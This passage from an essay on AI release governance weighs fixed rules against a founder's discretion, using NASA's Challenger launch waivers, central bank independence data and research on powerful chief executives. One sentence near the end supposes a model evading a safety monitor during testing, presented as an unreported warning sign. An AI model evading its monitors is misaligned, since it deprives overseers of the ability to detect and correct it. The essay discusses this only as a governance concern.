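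The remaining argument for fixed rules is that they make it easier to withstand pressure at the moment of decision. The best plan tends to stop looking best when it has to be carried out, a problem called time inconsistency, so a leader has reason to commit to a rule early. This helps only if the rule is still in force at launch.

### The waivers before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber O-ring sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, held hearings, reviewed NASA's records, and reported that June.

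The commission found that NASA had a rule that should have stopped the flight. After a mission in April 1985 came back with serious damage to a seal, the agency placed a launch constraint on later flights, which barred them until someone resolved the problem or formally waived the constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row and then for Challenger's last flight. The senior officials who approved that launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The commission concluded that NASA had no system requiring every level of management to consider them.

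The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch criterion for the temperature of the joint, and that the engineers were proposing a new one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Mulloy, who had waived the rule that would have stopped the launch, had used the absence of another rule to argue against engineers whose judgement was correct.

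The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote in an appendix that the criteria in NASA's reviews had gradually become less strict. Each time a shuttle returned safely, people took this as a reason to accept the same risk again. An AI company could easily do the same after releasing several models with weak safeguards and seeing no disaster.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan qualified the commission's account. She concluded from archival research that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, which allowed waivers, and had slowly come to regard damaged seals as normal. If she is right, punishing people who break rules would not have saved the crew. Automatically sending every waiver to someone who had not approved the previous ones might have helped more.

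### Central banks in law and in practice

The longest statistical record concerns central banks, which governments are tempted to use for short-term ends. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, compared banks' legal independence with their independence in practice in up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. Their legal index combined scores from 0 to 1 on 16 features of each bank's charter, including the governor's term of office, who prevails in a dispute over policy, and how much the bank may lend to the government. They measured independence in practice by how often the governor changed, since a government that keeps replacing governors can keep choosing obedient ones.

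| Country | Legal independence, 1980s (0 to 1) | Changes of governor a year, 1950–89 | Average yearly inflation, 1980s (converted from logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 0.93 | 318% |
| Iceland | 0.34 | 0.03 | 38% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.20 | 3% |

On paper, Argentina's central bank was more than twice as independent as Japan's. Its governor had a legal term of four years, but governors lasted about a year on average. By tradition, they offered to resign whenever the government changed, or even just the finance minister, so the bank could be made dependent without anyone breaking the law.

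Cukierman and colleagues related both measures to inflation, expressed as the share of its value that money loses in a year. In industrial countries, more legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, turnover explained a good deal of the variation in inflation, while legal independence explained none. They estimated that if a country with 11 per cent inflation began replacing its governor every two years instead of every five, its inflation would rise to about 23 per cent.

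The result for industrial countries came almost entirely from limits on lending to the government. Provisions about the bank's objectives, its governor's appointment or who makes policy had no measurable effect of their own. This gives some support to specific prohibitions over statements of purpose, which make up most of what AI companies have put in their founding documents.

Turnover is an imperfect measure of a central bank's independence. A governor who always does what the government wants may stay for decades, and Iceland had the lowest turnover of the industrial countries but the highest inflation. Turnover and inflation also affect each other. Cukierman and colleagues found that high turnover in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, but that high inflation also predicted more turnover, probably because a central bank that fails to control inflation loses public respect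 and finds it harder to resist the government.

Much of the later literature links independent central banks with lower and steadier inflation, and Garriga (2016) cites many such studies. But critics cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* object that countries may set up independent banks because they already want stability. Likewise, an AI company may write a strict framework because it is already cautious, in which case its good record would be weak evidence that the framework works.

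Central banks are also imperfect evidence for rules, because an independent governor has a great deal of discretion and the law mainly protects that discretion from politicians. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is a safety officer or committee that can refuse a release without being removed. It would be useful to count how often companies replace such people and check whether the departures follow refusals.

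### Powerful chief executives

Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, tested a prediction drawn from Sah and Stiglitz's work that a firm where one person decides should have more very good and very bad results, because errors partly cancel out when several people share a decision. They followed 336 large American firms from 1992 to 1999, leaving out banks and utilities. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he had founded the firm, was the only manager on its board, or also held the other top titles.

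The share prices of firms run by founders were about 22 per cent more volatile, after allowing for factors such as size, age, debt, industry and the chief executive's shareholding. The other two measures showed the same pattern, but less consistently. The effect appeared almost entirely in industries where managers have a lot of freedom, which presumably include AI. Adams and colleagues compared the fifth of firms with the most powerful chief executives to the fifth with the least powerful. Both the best and the worst performers were in the first group.

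Average results did not clearly favour either side. Firms run by founders had higher profits and market values, firms whose chief executive was the only manager on the board had lower profits, and whether the chief executive held several titles made no difference. Adams and colleagues also found no connection between volatility and whether the chief executive helped choose the directors. They point out that outside directors depend on the chief executive for information about the firm whether or not he helped choose them. This is a concern for anyone who relies on independent directors to restrain a founder but gives them no staff.

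Later research gives some support to founders' discretion. Tuck School of Business' *The Case for Powerful CEOs* describes Gordon Phillips's finding that powerful chief executives are more likely to succeed when their firm's product market is changing quickly. Few markets change faster than the one for AI models. But the finding concerns the firm's success, and a release can make a company a great deal of money while harming other people.

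A wider spread of results matters little to an investor who owns shares in 300 companies, because the winners make up for the losers. It matters much more when the worst result is a catastrophe. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and the spread grows by 22 per cent while the average stays the same. The chance of a result at least three of the original standard deviations below the average then rises about fivefold, from one in 740 to one in 143. Real outcomes need not follow a bell curve, and share prices are a poor measure of danger to the public. Still, someone who expects a founder and a committee to do equally well on average has reason to prefer the committee for decisions that could end in catastrophe.

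The sample probably understates the worst results. Adams and colleagues chose firms that were in the Fortune 500 in 1998, so a firm that had collapsed before then under a reckless founder would be missing.

### What carries over to model releases

The studies of central banks and chief executives could find patterns because the first had 214 combinations of country and decade to compare, and the second had more than 2,000 combinations of firm and year. AI companies have made only a few well-documented release decisions. Suppose that one release in 50 causes a disaster at a company that follows strict rules, and one in 25 at a company whose founder decides alone. After 20 releases each, there is about a 30 per cent chance that neither has had a disaster. The founder could then truthfully claim that his record was as good as the other company's, even though each of his releases was twice as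 likely to cause a disaster.

Secrecy makes even this comparison difficult. Anyone can look up a country's inflation or a firm's share price, but it took an official inquiry to uncover NASA's waivers. An AI company may have a warning sign like the damaged seals, such as a model that evaded a monitor in testing but did no harm. If the company does not report it, outsiders will count the release as a success.

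One way of looking for trouble does carry over. Someone with access to the records can see that waivers have become routine, or that a safety officer has left a four-year job after one year, before anything goes badly wrong. They can do this without knowing how dangerous the model is.

Some harms are easier to undo than others. A central bank that lets inflation rise can bring it down again, though doing so causes some harm. After Challenger, NASA grounded its shuttles for more than two and a half years and redesigned the joint that had failed. But a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, and withdrawing a model will not end an epidemic it has helped someone start. Holding a model back can also do lasting harm, for instance if criminals attack a hospital while its defenders wait for better tools, but the company can usually reverse that decision the following month.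 This is a reason to give a leader wide discretion to hold a model back, but to make it much harder for him to waive a rule that forbids its release.
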